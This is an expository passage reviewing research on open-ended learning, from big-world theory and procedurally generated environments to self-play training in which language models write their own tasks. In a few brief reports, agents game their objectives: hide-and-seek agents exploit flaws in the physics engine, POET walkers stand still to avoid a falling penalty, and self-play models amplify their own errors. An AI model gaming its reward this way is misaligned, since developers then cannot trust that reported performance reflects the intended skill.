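Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe this situation mathematically. They define an agent's capacity as the most information that its memory can hold about its past observations. The agent's error is the gap between its predictions and the best predictions possible with the complete history. They split this error into forgetting, which is the loss of information that would have helped with later predictions, and "implasticity", which is the failure to take in such information when it arrives. The mouse's error does not increase when it forgets a maze it will never visit again.

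Kumar and colleagues want researchers to build simulated environments in which the best agent of any limited size never stops learning. An environment doesn't meet this goal just by being larger than the agent. If the mouse entered a random maze on every run, an agent with room for 100 answers would earn 0.55 whichever 100 it kept. Replacing old answers with new ones wouldn't increase that, so the agent would have no reason to keep learning once its memory was full.

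Kumar and colleagues also want an agent's error to keep falling by a fixed factor each time its capacity is multiplied by a fixed factor. In what they call a 1-complex environment, for example, the smallest possible error is proportional to 1/c for an agent of capacity c, so multiplying the capacity by ten cuts that error to a tenth. In noughts and crosses, the error reaches zero once the agent can store the right moves. They took the idea from language models, whose errors also fall in this way as developers use more computing power. They call this property "no diminishing returns", but the absolute gains shrink. Going from a capacity of 1 to 10 removes 90% of the original error, and going from 10 to 100 removes another 9%.

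### An agent inside its environment

Kumar and colleagues assume that the agent's capacity is limited. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive the limit by placing the agent inside its environment. They consider an unbounded environment that can run any program and follows the same local rule everywhere, such as Conway's Game of Life on an infinite grid. An agent in the Game of Life would be a finite group of cells that receives inputs from its surroundings and produces outputs. With 20 cells, each alive or dead, it has about a million possible states. If its inputs never change, it must return to an earlier state within about a million steps and then repeat itself forever.

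"Bigger" here refers to the number of possible states, not the length of the shortest description. A short program can list every string of 1,000 binary digits, but most of these strings have no description much shorter than 1,000 bits. Similarly, a world with simple rules can contain an agent whose shortest description is longer than that of the whole world, because describing the agent may also require specifying its location.

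Lewandowski and colleagues propose "interactivity" as a measure of how well an agent can keep adapting. For the next T steps, it is

K(future) − K(future | past),

where "past" and "future" are the sequences of the agent's inputs and outputs, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. An agent that always turns left has an interactivity near zero because its future is simple. One that follows coin flips also scores near zero, because the past doesn't help to predict the next flips. The score is high only if the future would take many bits to describe from scratch but few for someone who knew the past.

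Their main theorem is that the highest possible interactivity depends on the agent's capacity C. It can't exceed K(future), since the second term is never negative. If the agent generates the whole sequence, then its design and starting state determine the future, so K(future) is at most about C. For a lower bound, they construct an agent that uses a fraction α of its capacity to simulate a smaller agent and the rest to store past behaviour. It searches through the possible futures for the one with the highest score. Together, these results give

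αC − c ≤ highest interactivity ≤ C + c′,

where c and c′ are constants. A larger agent can therefore reach a higher interactivity, but no agent can go far beyond its own capacity.

The upper bound relies on the agent generating the whole sequence, but the definition of interactivity also counts inputs from outside. Suppose an agent with 10 bits of memory watches a repeating tape of a million random bits. Describing its future inputs takes about a million bits from scratch, but almost none given the past inputs. By the definition, the agent's interactivity is about a million bits, far above its capacity. The proof therefore seems to hold only if the agent's inputs add little complexity.

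High interactivity also doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. An agent that stored a million coin flips and then acted them out would score about a million on interactivity without earning any reward. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the link they propose between interactivity and the ability to adapt is speculative.

### The experiment with linear and nonlinear networks

No agent can calculate its interactivity exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore estimate it from prediction errors. They make two copies of a predictor of the agent's behaviour. One copy stays frozen while the other learns at every step. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. To score well, the agent has to behave in ways that the predictor can't yet predict but can quickly learn to.

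The paper proves that an agent that stops learning can't be the best at this task, which follows almost directly from how the score is defined. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero. If the agent's policy stays fixed, the predictor can eventually learn it, and then there is nothing more to gain. The proof doesn't show that agents with other goals must keep learning. For example, an agent that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly doesn't need to.

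In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, which avoids the theorem's problem with outside inputs. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, which a neural network produced from the previous action. At every step, the researchers simulated the next ten actions, scored them and adjusted the network to raise the score.

They compared two kinds of network. A deep linear network multiplies and adds numbers in several layers. A ReLU network also replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets it represent much more complicated relationships. The linear network kept its score up by producing actions that rose and fell in a wave whose shape kept changing. The predictor could follow the wave for a short time but had to keep learning to stay accurate. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure.

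Making the linear network wider raised its score slightly, and making it deeper raised the score a lot. The extra depth let the network change its behaviour faster, but it didn't let the network represent more complicated behaviour, because several linear layers in a row can always be replaced by a single one. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an agent's design limits how well it can keep adapting, but it doesn't directly test the theorem's link between interactivity and memory.

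The results also don't show that linear networks are better learners in general. The networks had at most four layers, and the predictor was also linear, which may have favoured a policy that the predictor could easily follow. Training also required calculating how each change to the policy would affect the predictor's learning over ten future steps. For a four-layer network, this is like training a 40-layer one, and Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU network failed.

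## Environments that grow harder as the agent improves

An agent can run out of things to learn in a fixed environment, but it can also fail because the environment is too hard at the start. The 20-step lock is too hard in this way when it shows only whether the whole sequence was right. Suppose a trainer starts with a lock that needs only the first button, and adds the next step each time the agent succeeds. The agent already knows the earlier buttons, so it needs one or two attempts at each length, for an average of 30 in total. If it started with the full lock, it would need about 524,000 on average.

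This trainer had to know the combination. Researchers working with games and simulated worlds have tried to produce a suitable series of challenges when nobody knows the solutions in advance. They have generated levels at random, let agents compete with each other, and trained programs to design the environments.

### Thousands of levels from one program

In procedural generation, a program builds each level of a game by placing walls, enemies and treasure at random within certain rules. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that work this way, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, for 200 million steps, then tested them on new levels. With small training sets, agents in almost every game did much better on the levels they had practised than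 on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap.

A rough calculation suggests why so many levels help. The games have 15 possible actions, so a memorised solution with 100 moves takes up to 391 bits. Solutions to 100 levels would fit into about 5 kilobytes, but solutions to 10,000 levels would need about 490 kilobytes. A general skill such as dodging enemies takes the same space regardless of the number of levels. As the number of levels grows, memorising becomes harder and the general skill becomes more useful, even though training doesn't explicitly look for the shortest policy.

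The larger training set is hardly more complex by Kolmogorov's measure. If the generator builds each level from a numbered seed, describing the first 100,000 levels takes only about 10 bits more than describing the first 100. The extra levels still matter to an agent that sees only the levels and not the generator's program.

In many of the games, agents also did better on the training levels themselves once the training set was large enough. This is unusual, since a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the mixture of levels acts as a curriculum, because an agent can learn from the easy levels what it needs for the hard ones. The generator produces levels suited to every stage of learning, although it doesn't adapt to the agent's progress.

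They also tested agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the 20th. Putting the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

### XLand and the size of the task pool

Procgen changes the layout of a game but keeps its rules. XLand (DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) also varies what the player has to do. Each task in this simulated three-dimensional world combines a terrain with objects, a goal for each player and, in some tasks, other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they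 come close together. Some tasks hide these rules, so the player has to experiment. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but a program that can build them all needs only about 133 bits to specify one of 10⁴⁰.

The team's agent, AdA, attempts each task several times. Each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent learns to use this memory, and the weights stay fixed during tests. Extra attempts improved AdA's performance on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did.

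To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained networks of the same size on two pools of tasks.

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

The agents trained on the large pool scored higher on new tasks. The difference was greater for the larger of two networks, and at the 20th percentile of scores, which reflects the tasks an agent handles badly. The Adaptive Agents Team suggests that large networks are especially likely to overfit a small pool. Overfitting is possible even with the small pool's 200 million tasks because they reuse the same 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, so they vary less than their number suggests.

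More tasks don't help much if none of them requires the missing skill. Human players could solve one hand-designed task by using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, where AdA trained. The researchers also compared two task pools of equal size but different complexity, and found that simple environments can limit the benefit of a larger network.

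### Hide-and-seek

An opponent that is also learning can supply harder challenges without anybody designing them, as the earlier versions of AlphaGo Zero did for the later ones. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) studied this effect in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a space with walls, boxes and two ramps. Players can carry the boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, the hiders get a reward of 1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. The hiders have some time to prepare at the start of each game, while the seekers can't move.

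The rewards never mention boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both.

| New strategy | Team | Approximate number of games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | Early in training |
| Building shelters from boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into shelters with a ramp | Seekers | 100 million |
| Moving the ramps away and locking them | Hiders | 110 million |
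| Riding on top of a box to the shelter | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | More than 380 million |

Each strategy made the previous one less effective and gave the other team a reason to find a new one. Because one team's gain is the other's loss, two teams that improve equally can earn the same rewards as two that have stopped learning. To detect new strategies, Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how often the agents moved and locked each type of object.

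The simulator's physics stayed the same throughout. An agent can ride a box because it can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. This was true from the first game, but it was of little use until the hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Competition led the agents to discover a consequence of the rules that the people who wrote them hadn't noticed.

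The fixed rules also limited how far the competition could go, because the seekers have no tools left once the hiders have locked every box and ramp. Baker and colleagues call the range of strategies "inherently bounded" and think the game is unlikely to produce more than these six stages. The hiders had still not solved the game, since teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking everything. Variety mattered here too, as fewer of the strategies appeared when the researchers randomised the layout less.

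To test whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything useful beyond the game, the researchers trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had previously been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the tasks. But in building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch and ended up no better. They had already built shelters in millions of games, so most of their shelter-building skill must have been tied to hide-and-seek.

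### Terrains and walkers

Unlike hide-and-seek, which changes only the opponent, POET, an algorithm from Uber AI Labs, changes the physical world. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used it to train two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional simulation. A terrain can include gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and eight numbers and a random seed describe it completely. Each terrain has its own walker, controlled by a network with about 2,800 weights.

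POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three operations. It makes new terrains by slightly changing those whose walkers do well, and keeps only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, giving priority to the most unusual. It trains every walker on its own terrain. It tests walkers on each other's terrains, and replaces a terrain's walker if another does better. A walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A score of at least 230 at the end of the course counts as success.

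The researchers tried to train new walkers directly on five of the hard terrains that POET had created and solved, using the same optimisation method and making five attempts on each terrain. The best scores on terrains with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, and the other two terrains gave similar results. These walkers learned to go forward and stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. A walker that tries to jump has to fall many times before it scores higher than a walker that stops.

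A second comparison used a gradual curriculum. The walker started on flat ground, and each time it did well enough, the obstacles became slightly more like those of a chosen target terrain. This often worked for the easiest of three groups of targets but fell short for the two harder groups. One reason is that the best preparation for a terrain may be a different kind of terrain, which a person designing a curriculum would be unlikely to choose. In one run of POET, the walker on flat ground moved in a crouch. A copy of it on ground with small stumps kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this walker back to the flat ground, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

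Such transfers were common. In three long runs, about half of the roughly 19,000 checks per run found a better walker for a terrain. Without transfers, POET never produced and solved a terrain in the hardest group.

These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The targets were terrains that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a terrain somebody else chooses. The gradual curriculum also got only as much training as POET had used on the line of terrains that led to the target. That excludes POET's training on many other terrains, even though there was no way to tell beforehand which terrains would be useful. The results still show that some problems are much easier to solve by way of other problems than by working on them directly.

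### Rewarding a designer with regret

POET uses fixed score limits to decide whether a terrain has the right difficulty. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead trained a network to design levels. The network's reward is hard to choose, because a designer rewarded when the agent fails will build impossible levels. Placing walls at random requires no reward, but it almost never produces anything like a maze.

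Their method, PAIRED, uses two agents that both try to solve each level. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train. The antagonist works with the designer, and the two earn the difference between the antagonist's reward and the protagonist's,

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

where U is the reward an agent earns in the level. The antagonist's performance stands in for the best possible one, which nobody knows.

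Suppose the agents have to reach a goal and earn more if they get there quickly. At some point in training, their average rewards in four levels might be as follows.

| Level | Protagonist | Antagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One wall in the way | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Long maze | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer trained to make the protagonist fail would wall in the goal. If its reward is regret instead, it gets nothing for that level, because the antagonist also fails, and nothing for the empty room, because both agents succeed. At first it gets the most for the single wall, more than for the long maze, because the antagonist gets a higher reward for a short path. Once the protagonist has learned to go round the wall and also gets 0.80 there, the regret for that level falls to zero and the long maze becomes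 the best choice. Regret therefore tends to favour the easiest level that the protagonist can't yet solve.

The researchers compared PAIRED with random levels and with a designer built to make the agent fail. In a simple grid world where agents see only the nearby squares, only PAIRED agents kept learning to solve longer mazes. In a labyrinth designed by people, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained on that designer's levels and none for those trained on random levels. In a harder maze, also designed by people, PAIRED agents succeeded in only 18% of attempts, and the others never did. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so 18% means nine successes.

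The antagonist is also an imperfect measure of what is possible. If a level has a solution that neither agent can find, the designer gets no reward for it. The designer can also get too much reward for levels that depend on luck, because Dennis and colleagues estimate regret as the antagonist's best result over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. Suppose a level gives a score of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In four attempts, the antagonist scores 1 at least once with a probability of 94%, so the estimated regret averages about 0.44. The designer would get nearly as much reward for this level as for the wall in the table, although there is nothing to learn from it.

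Dennis and colleagues prove that if the designer and both agents reach a point where neither side can do better, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They note that training may never reach that point.

The same idea can help choose among existing tasks. AdA trained on an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, and a new task entered only if its estimate was higher than the lowest in the archive. Agents trained this way scored much higher than agents given random tasks. The tasks in the archive also became more complex as AdA improved, although the method didn't select for complexity directly.

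### Where the designers run out

A program that designs environments can change only what its developers allow. POET's obstacles have maximum sizes, so Wang and colleagues expect that the difficulty can eventually "max out". The walker's body is also fixed, which limits how far it can learn to jump.

PAIRED's designer chooses where to place the agent, the goal and the walls. Even a 15 by 15 grid allows 2²²⁵ arrangements of walls, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷, so no agent could practise on them all. But the shortest path to the goal is never longer than 224 steps, and an agent that explores every corridor and remembers where it has been will solve any level that has a solution. After that, it can only get faster. An agent may therefore have little to learn from a huge number of levels if one skill is enough for all of them.

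Earle and Togelius (2024) write in *Autoverse* that nobody has yet seen literally open-ended learning in such environments, and that learning "generally stops at a rather low capability ceiling". They hypothesize that the environments are part of the cause, because even a capable and motivated agent would learn little in an empty white room. They also suspect that agents often never start learning, since rewards in a randomly generated world may be too rare to find by chance.

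Their system, Autoverse, addresses the first problem by letting the rules of a game change as well as its layout. Each game takes place on a grid, and its rules replace one small pattern of tiles with another, much as a cellular automaton updates its cells. A mutation might create a rule that turns a wall into food when the player pushes against it. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the games in which a search program needs the most steps to find its best solution. Earle and Togelius address the second problem by training a network to imitate the search program's solutions before the network learns by playing.

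Most of the games that evolved were chaotic, with the majority of tiles changing at every step. One likely reason is that a search program rarely reaches the same position twice in such a game, so it has to search for longer. But an agent doesn't necessarily learn much from a game that is hard to search, just as language models learned nothing from the chaotic rule 30 that they could use for prediction. Earle and Togelius think the most interesting games settle into a stable pattern that the player can then disturb.

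Autoverse hasn't shown that changing the rules raises the limit on what an agent can learn. The networks that imitated the search scored 166 on new games if they could see the rules and 152 if they couldn't, each with an uncertainty of about 16. According to the abstract, further learning in evolving games made the agents better and more general, but the paper's tables of results cover only the imitation stage, and the conclusion lists using the search's solutions to jump-start reinforcement learning as future work.

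### The case for exploring environments

In their 2022 paper *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Minqi Jiang, Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette argue more broadly that the main difficulty in AI is shifting from how to learn from data to which data to learn from. In reinforcement learning, "exploration" usually means trying unfamiliar actions within one environment. They extend the term to the search for useful data of any kind, including data for models that learn only by prediction, and consider this search necessary to keep open-ended learning going. In this sense, POET explores many terrains, but only those that its eight numbers can describe. A wider search would also need a reliable way to recognise useful data, and an estimate of regret can fail at this, as it does in the game of luck.

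The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for today's language-model agents, which often fail when familiar tools or rules change. It distinguishes three things developers might increase. In the mouse's maze, they could record more runs, set new tasks such as finding the exit, or change how the maze works, such as by making the floor slippery. The paper calls only the last "environment scaling". A new Procgen level would therefore probably count as a new task, because its rules are the same, while a new rule about colliding objects in XLand would count as a new environment.

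Two environments that differ only in their hidden code don't count as different. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between environments E and E′ as

d(E, E′) = max D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′)),

where z is the record of everything an agent observes and does over a fixed number of steps, P is the probability of each such record, and D is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The maximum is over a chosen set of policies π. If two mazes differ only in what is behind a door, their distance is zero for policies that never open it and positive as soon as the set includes one that does.

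Kolmogorov complexity is their conceptual ideal for measuring an environment's complexity, but it can't be computed, and the number of lines of code depends heavily on the programmer's style and tools. They recommend measures of what an agent has to do, such as the length of the shortest solution, the number of useful choices at each step and the delay before feedback arrives. These measures can rise even when the code hardly changes. For example, lengthening the lock from 20 to 40 steps changes one number in the program but makes random success about a million times less likely.

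The paper's main mathematical argument is that training on many tasks in one environment does not, in general, maximise average performance across environments with different rules. This is correct, but it doesn't show that training on more environments will produce an agent that can handle rules it has never seen. AdA provides some evidence for that, although its 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks. Zhang and colleagues report no training experiment of their own.

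They describe two ways to produce new environments. The first is a conventional program that generates them from explicit rules, so developers can test whether the rules work and change one at a time. A language model can add content, such as the text of simulated web pages, without changing those rules. *EnvScaler* (2026), one of the projects they cite, generates new environments by varying the tools an agent can use and how those tools behave. The second is a generative world model, a network that learns from video and other records how a world responds to actions. Genie 3, released in 2025, creates interactive worlds from a written description.

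World models offer more variety than hand-written rules, but they are harder to check. Like any simulator, they can't supply facts about the real world that their training data and developers didn't provide. Errors in the model can become part of what the agent learns. The hide-and-seek agents found and exploited small inaccuracies in a carefully written physics engine, and a network that has only learned to imitate physics may well contain more such errors.

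Zhang and colleagues consider the objection that agents trained in synthetic worlds may learn quirks of those worlds that don't carry over to real software. They reply that controlled changes to the rules are still useful for developing methods of adaptation, because real platforms rarely provide such changes. They largely accept that an agent for one stable setting may need only a wider range of tasks there. They suggest training such an agent on many slight variations of that setting, so that a small change to a menu or layout doesn't make it fail.

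## Language models that write their own tasks

POET and PAIRED could vary only the obstacles and walls that their developers had provided for. A language model can write a new problem about almost anything it has read about, then train on its own attempts to solve it. If this kept working, a model could keep improving after human data ran out. But a model that simply trains on its own text doesn't improve, and a model that writes its own problems may build its mistakes into them.

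### Retraining on a model's own output

Suppose a model answers a large number of questions, and a successor learns to predict those answers. If Q stands for the first model's probabilities and R for the successor's, the successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the first model's answers. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits per answer that the successor needs because its probabilities differ from Q. Training can reduce only D(Q‖R), which is zero when the two models agree exactly. As Zenil and colleagues point out, the best possible successor is therefore a copy. If the first model is right 60% of the time, so is the copy. Answering at a low temperature would often raise this figure, but only once, because the successor would then already give its favourite answer every time.

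Real copies are less exact, because the successor sees only a sample. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a rare exception, and the successor trains on 1,000 answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the exception. A successor that simply matched the frequencies in its data would then never mention it, and neither would any later model in the series. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance V that two randomly chosen answers differ. If each model in a series matches the frequencies in N answers from the one before, then on average

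V(next) = (1 − 1/N) × V.

Half the diversity is gone after about 693 rounds with 1,000 answers per round, or after about 69 rounds with 100. Eventually only one answer is left, and which one it is depends on chance.

This is a simple case of model collapse, the loss or distortion that can build up when generative models train on each other's output. These numbers don't predict how fast a language model would collapse, because a neural network doesn't just copy frequencies. According to Zenil and colleagues' survey of earlier work, replacing all the data with synthetic text in each round can destroy rare cases, but keeping the old data or correcting the new data can prevent this.

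### Adding outside data

Suppose instead that part of each round's training data comes from outside, and the previous model writes the rest. Let P be the probabilities in the outside data, Q₀ those of the first model, and αₛ the outside share in round s. If there is enough data to ignore sampling errors, the model after n rounds satisfies

Qₙ − P = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ) × (Q₀ − P),

so each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₛ. If the outside data give a certain answer 80% of the time and the first model gives it 60% of the time, the initial error is 20 percentage points. A round with half its data from outside cuts this to 10.

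Zenil and colleagues use this formula to show that the error can tend to zero even when the outside share does too. With αₛ = 1/(s + 1), the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The fraction of the error that remains after n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. With αₛ = 1/(s + 1)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the remaining fraction is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which never falls below one half.

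| Rounds completed | Error left with α = 1/(s + 1) | Error left with α = 1/(s + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| Limit | 0% | 50% |

The total amount of outside data explains the difference. If every round uses the same amount of data, the faster-shrinking shares never add up to more than about 0.64 of one round. The slower-shrinking shares add up to 4.2 rounds after 99 rounds and keep growing without limit. Because of sampling errors, the number of outside examples in each round must also keep growing. One schedule that works uses (s + 1)² examples in round s, so round 99 has 10,000 examples, of which 100 come from outside.

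However, a model whose error has fallen to zero only reproduces the outside data. To become better than its data, it needs a way to select good answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer but only one wrong answer in ten. Of the accepted answers, 0.6/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 94%, are right, so a successor that imitates them does much better than the original model, even though the original wrote all of the successor's training text. Verifiable rewards provide this selection, but somebody still has to supply the problems.

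### A proposer and a solver

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model both writes the problems and solves them. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. As the solver, the model tries to predict this output without running anything. If the program reverses a list and drops the first item, and the input is 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 2, 1. The solver earns a reward for right answers, and the proposer's reward rises as the solver fails more often.

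R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in the same year, does not use an interpreter. Its two models, a proposer and a solver, start as copies of the same base model. The proposer writes questions, and the solver answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct. The proposer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers match the most common one. This reward is meant to favour questions of medium difficulty, but it also favours questions whose most common answer is less likely to be right.

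*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a later method, reports tests of Absolute Zero and R-Zero on four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Absolute Zero raised the average score on eleven sets of mathematics and reasoning questions by 3.5 to 8.9 percentage points, and R-Zero raised it by 3.3 to 9.4. Absolute Zero trains models only on programs, but it also improved their mathematics, raising one model's score on MATH500 from 68.2% to 76.2%.

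The gains don't continue for long. Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero gets worse after three or four rounds, as the share of correct answers among the majority answers it trains on falls from 79% to 63%. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) likewise reports that such systems often level off or collapse after a few rounds. The best results may also not be typical of the method. *GASP* (2026) notes that the published Absolute Zero model came from a single training run, and that its developers chose the best version by its scores on the benchmarks they reported.

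### What the proposer and solver both know

Liu and colleagues blame the plateaus partly on "information symmetry", meaning that the proposer and the solver have the same information. They argue that such a proposer can't create a real challenge for the solver, so its questions become simpler and more repetitive.

This is too strong for problems that are easier to set than to solve. A proposer can multiply two large primes and ask a solver for the factors of the product. It can also write a program whose output it can't predict, because the interpreter will compute the answer. A solver can learn a lot from such problems without receiving any new facts. The interpreter's results all follow from its own code, so if a pseudorandom generator makes the random choices, Absolute Zero receives no outside input after the start, and Mahoney's logarithmic bound applies to it.

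The argument is much stronger for facts about the world. Suppose a model has the wrong date for a treaty. As the proposer, it writes a question with the wrong date as the answer, and as the solver, it is rewarded for giving that date. More rounds make it more confident in the wrong date, and by the data-processing inequality they cannot supply the right one. Liu and colleagues call this build-up of errors "hallucination amplification". They address it by giving the proposer information that the solver doesn't have.

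### Questions from hidden documents

SPICE starts with 20,000 documents about mathematics and general subjects, without any ready-made questions. The same network acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it reads a passage and writes a question together with the answer, which it takes from the passage. The question may have four options, or it may ask for a number, an expression or a few words. As solver, the network has to answer without seeing the passage.

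The solver attempts each question eight times. If a fraction p of its answers are right, the results have a variance of v = p(1 − p), and the proposer's reward is

exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02).

The proposer earns the maximum reward of 1 when four of the solver's eight answers are right, about 0.82 when two are right, and 0.04 when none or all eight are right. It receives a penalty of 0.1 for an unusable question. As the solver improves, the proposer must therefore write harder questions to keep its reward high.

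The proposer's questions got harder as training went on. One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At step 50, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. By step 480, it asked how far away a star would be if a moon of a given size and distance exactly covered it during an eclipse. The solver from step 200 correctly answered 55% of the questions from the proposer at that step, but its success rate fell to 35% on questions from later proposers. Later solvers answered 85% of the step-200 proposer's questions correctly.

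| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed proposer with 32 billion parameters | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 43.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0% | 46.3% | 46.5% | 45.6% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 32.4% |

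SPICE had the highest average on all four models, but much of each gain probably has little to do with where the questions came from. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller Qwen model's score rose from 72.6% to between 89% and 93% with every method in the table. This looks more like the model learning to use knowledge it already had than the effect of a particular set of questions.

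Liu and colleagues also ran SPICE without documents on the smaller Qwen model, which reached 40.7%, compared with 43.9% with documents. In the main results, SPICE scored 44.9% with the same base model, so differences of a point may mean little. The model started at 35.8%, so self-play without documents produced more than half of the gain. The proposer's reward matters about as much as the documents do. With the documents but Absolute Zero's reward, the average fell to 40.7%, or to about 41.9% if we recalculate it from the scores by subject.

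A further test gives better evidence that the documents' content matters. Before training, the model averaged about 40% in mathematics and 28% in general reasoning. Training with only mathematical documents raised these averages to 53.4% and 29.8%, while training with only general documents raised them to 44.4% and 37.0%. Each collection mostly improved its own subject, which would be hard to explain if the documents had only made the prompts more varied.

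### Whole environments written as code

Each task in SPICE ends after the solver gives one answer. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write complete environments in which a solver can take many actions. Each environment is a Python program with one function that starts an episode and another that receives an action and returns the new state and reward. A simple example is a word game that gives the player six guesses and marks the correct letters after each one. In principle, the model could write any environment that a computer can run.

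The model that designs the environments also solves them. For each environment, the designer writes a hint of a few sentences, which must not give away the answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference between the average rewards is the designer's estimate of regret. In one environment, the hint raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.65, so the estimated regret was 0.35. The solver with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist, so impossible and very easy environments again have almost no regret.

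Regret makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how close the solver's success rate is to a target range of 40% to 60%, so the results don't test regret by itself. The designer also reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematical and scientific documents, and it can vary earlier high-regret environments stored in its memory.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 400 steps, with 24 games in each step. The designer replaced the games every four steps, so it supplied about 2,400 in total. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 30 billion parameters. None of the tests used the games from training. The fixed environments are RLVE, a set of 400 designed by hand, whose difficulty adjusts to the solver.

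| Test | Before training | Fixed environments | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 61.5 | 56.9 | 62.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 73.5 | 69.8 | 74.4 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 70.4 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| Programming | 43.2 | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Computer-generated puzzles (average of four tests) | 38.3 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Average of all eight tests | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

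About 82% of SPADE's gain comes from the four puzzle tests, which resemble the games it trains on more than the other tests do. The gains in competition mathematics were only 1.3 and 0.9 points, each less than half a problem on a 30-problem AIME competition. On the two smaller models, SPADE again had the best overall average, but the fixed environments improved competition mathematics scores more. The improvements in science and programming are more notable because the solver never practised on those tests.

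In a separate version, the designer wrote simulated databases and tools, and instructions for the solver to carry out. The largest model's score rose by 13.9 points on one test of tool use, 5.7 on another and 3.6 on a third. The gain was largest on the test that most resembled the generated environments, which fits the pattern in the puzzle results.

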